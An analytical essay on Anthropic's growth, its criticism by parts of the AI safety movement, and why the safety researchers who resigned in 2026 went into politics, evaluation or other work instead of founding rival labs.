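Even if everyone who worked at Anthropic in the summer of 2022 had stayed, they would now make up less than 1 percent of its staff. Nolan writes that most early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told her that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

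That is not surprising, because someone who joined a small research lab in 2021 had to take its mission on trust, while someone who joined in 2026 could also expect to own shares in one of the world's most valuable companies. Newer employees may care about safety just as much, but outsiders can learn less from their decision to join. Five people's impressions are also weak evidence of how thousands of colleagues think, especially since three of them had left.

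Anthropic's break with parts of the AI safety movement is easier to document because critics have spoken on the record. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He added that many researchers he knew considered it the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI by themselves. Coxon spoke there, ten days after arguing at Stanford that protesting against companies was less effective than organising nationally.

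The lab best known for safety can also be the most dangerous one. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a careful lab has a 60 percent chance of being first to build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance of losing control of it if it does. A careless rival has a 20 percent chance of being first and a 40 percent chance of losing control. The careful lab is then more likely to cause the disaster, by 12 percent to 8. This reasoning explains why some critics became more hostile to Anthropic as it took the lead.

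Anthropic replied that it had sought to create a race to the top on safety and remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". The reply defends Anthropic's intentions and its influence on rivals, but Adler's friends worry about what happens if the company wins. Care and good influence help with that only if they reduce the danger faster than Anthropic's progress increases it.

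Like the anonymous interviews, Adler's remark about researchers he knows is not a survey. He also co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so he has a professional interest in people not simply trusting the labs. Other members of the movement still work at Anthropic, and Hubinger's post suggests that some of them agree with much of the criticism.

### Why they did not start another lab

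Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 after a dispute over safety and founded a competitor, Anthropic, the next year. None of the people who publicly quit OpenAI or Anthropic over safety in 2026 is known to have founded a competitor. Coxon left the AI industry and took up politics, and Robinson called for practices borrowed from another industry.

Some of the 2026 dissenters may never have had the option of founding a lab, because training a frontier model has become far more expensive. Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, had raised $7 billion by August 2026, which would have covered Anthropic's spending on computing for about nine weeks. Investors will still give billions of dollars to famous researchers, but Coxon was 27 and Robinson specialised in transparency, whereas the Amodei group included people who had led the work on GPT-3.

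Unvested shares can explain why few people leave, but probably not what they do afterwards. In Klepper and Thompson's model, the shares raise the cost of leaving, so they may keep unhappy employees in their jobs. Coxon's case is unusual partly because he left just before his shares vested. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had worked there for years and had presumably received theirs. But a researcher who leaves early forfeits the same shares whether she founds a lab, joins a think tank or studies poetry.

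The dissenters' own arguments offer a better explanation for not founding another lab. Coxon thinks the race itself is the danger, and another lab would add a competitor. In 2020, Anthropic's founders could say that no lab at the frontier was careful enough, but a founder who said so today would have to explain why her company wouldn't follow the same path as Anthropic. Coxon also told students that they had about a year to contribute technically, after which "it's all politics for all of us". Anthropic took roughly two years to release its first model to the public, so someone who shares his forecast would expect a new lab to arrive too late.

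Dissenters also have more alternatives than they had in 2020. Legislators are considering AI bills, and labs now admit outside evaluators. Several former OpenAI employees have started organisations that try to influence the labs without competing with them.

| Venture | Founder or co-founder | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI | Tests frontier models |
| AI Futures Project | Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | Publishes forecasts of AI's progress and dangers |
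| AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute | Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI | Promotes independent audits of AI companies |
| Guidelight AI Standards | Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI | Sets safety benchmarks |

All of these cost far less than a frontier lab, and their founders don't have to build the technology they are worried about. But METR's origins go back to 2022, so former lab employees were already turning to outside evaluation before this year's resignations.

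Safe Superintelligence is the clearest counterexample, since Sutskever plainly did not think another lab would make things worse. But few dissenters are famous enough to raise billions of dollars without a product.

Humans& is a partial counterexample. Former employees of Anthropic, xAI and Google launched it in January 2026, and it raised $480 million to build AI that helps people work together. Andi Peng, a founder who had left Anthropic, said that Anthropic's enthusiasm for models that work alone for many hours had never motivated her. She disagreed about what AI was for, and investors could see a product in her alternative. It is much harder to see how investors would earn a return from Coxon's proposal to use 95 percent of the world's AI chips for something other than training.
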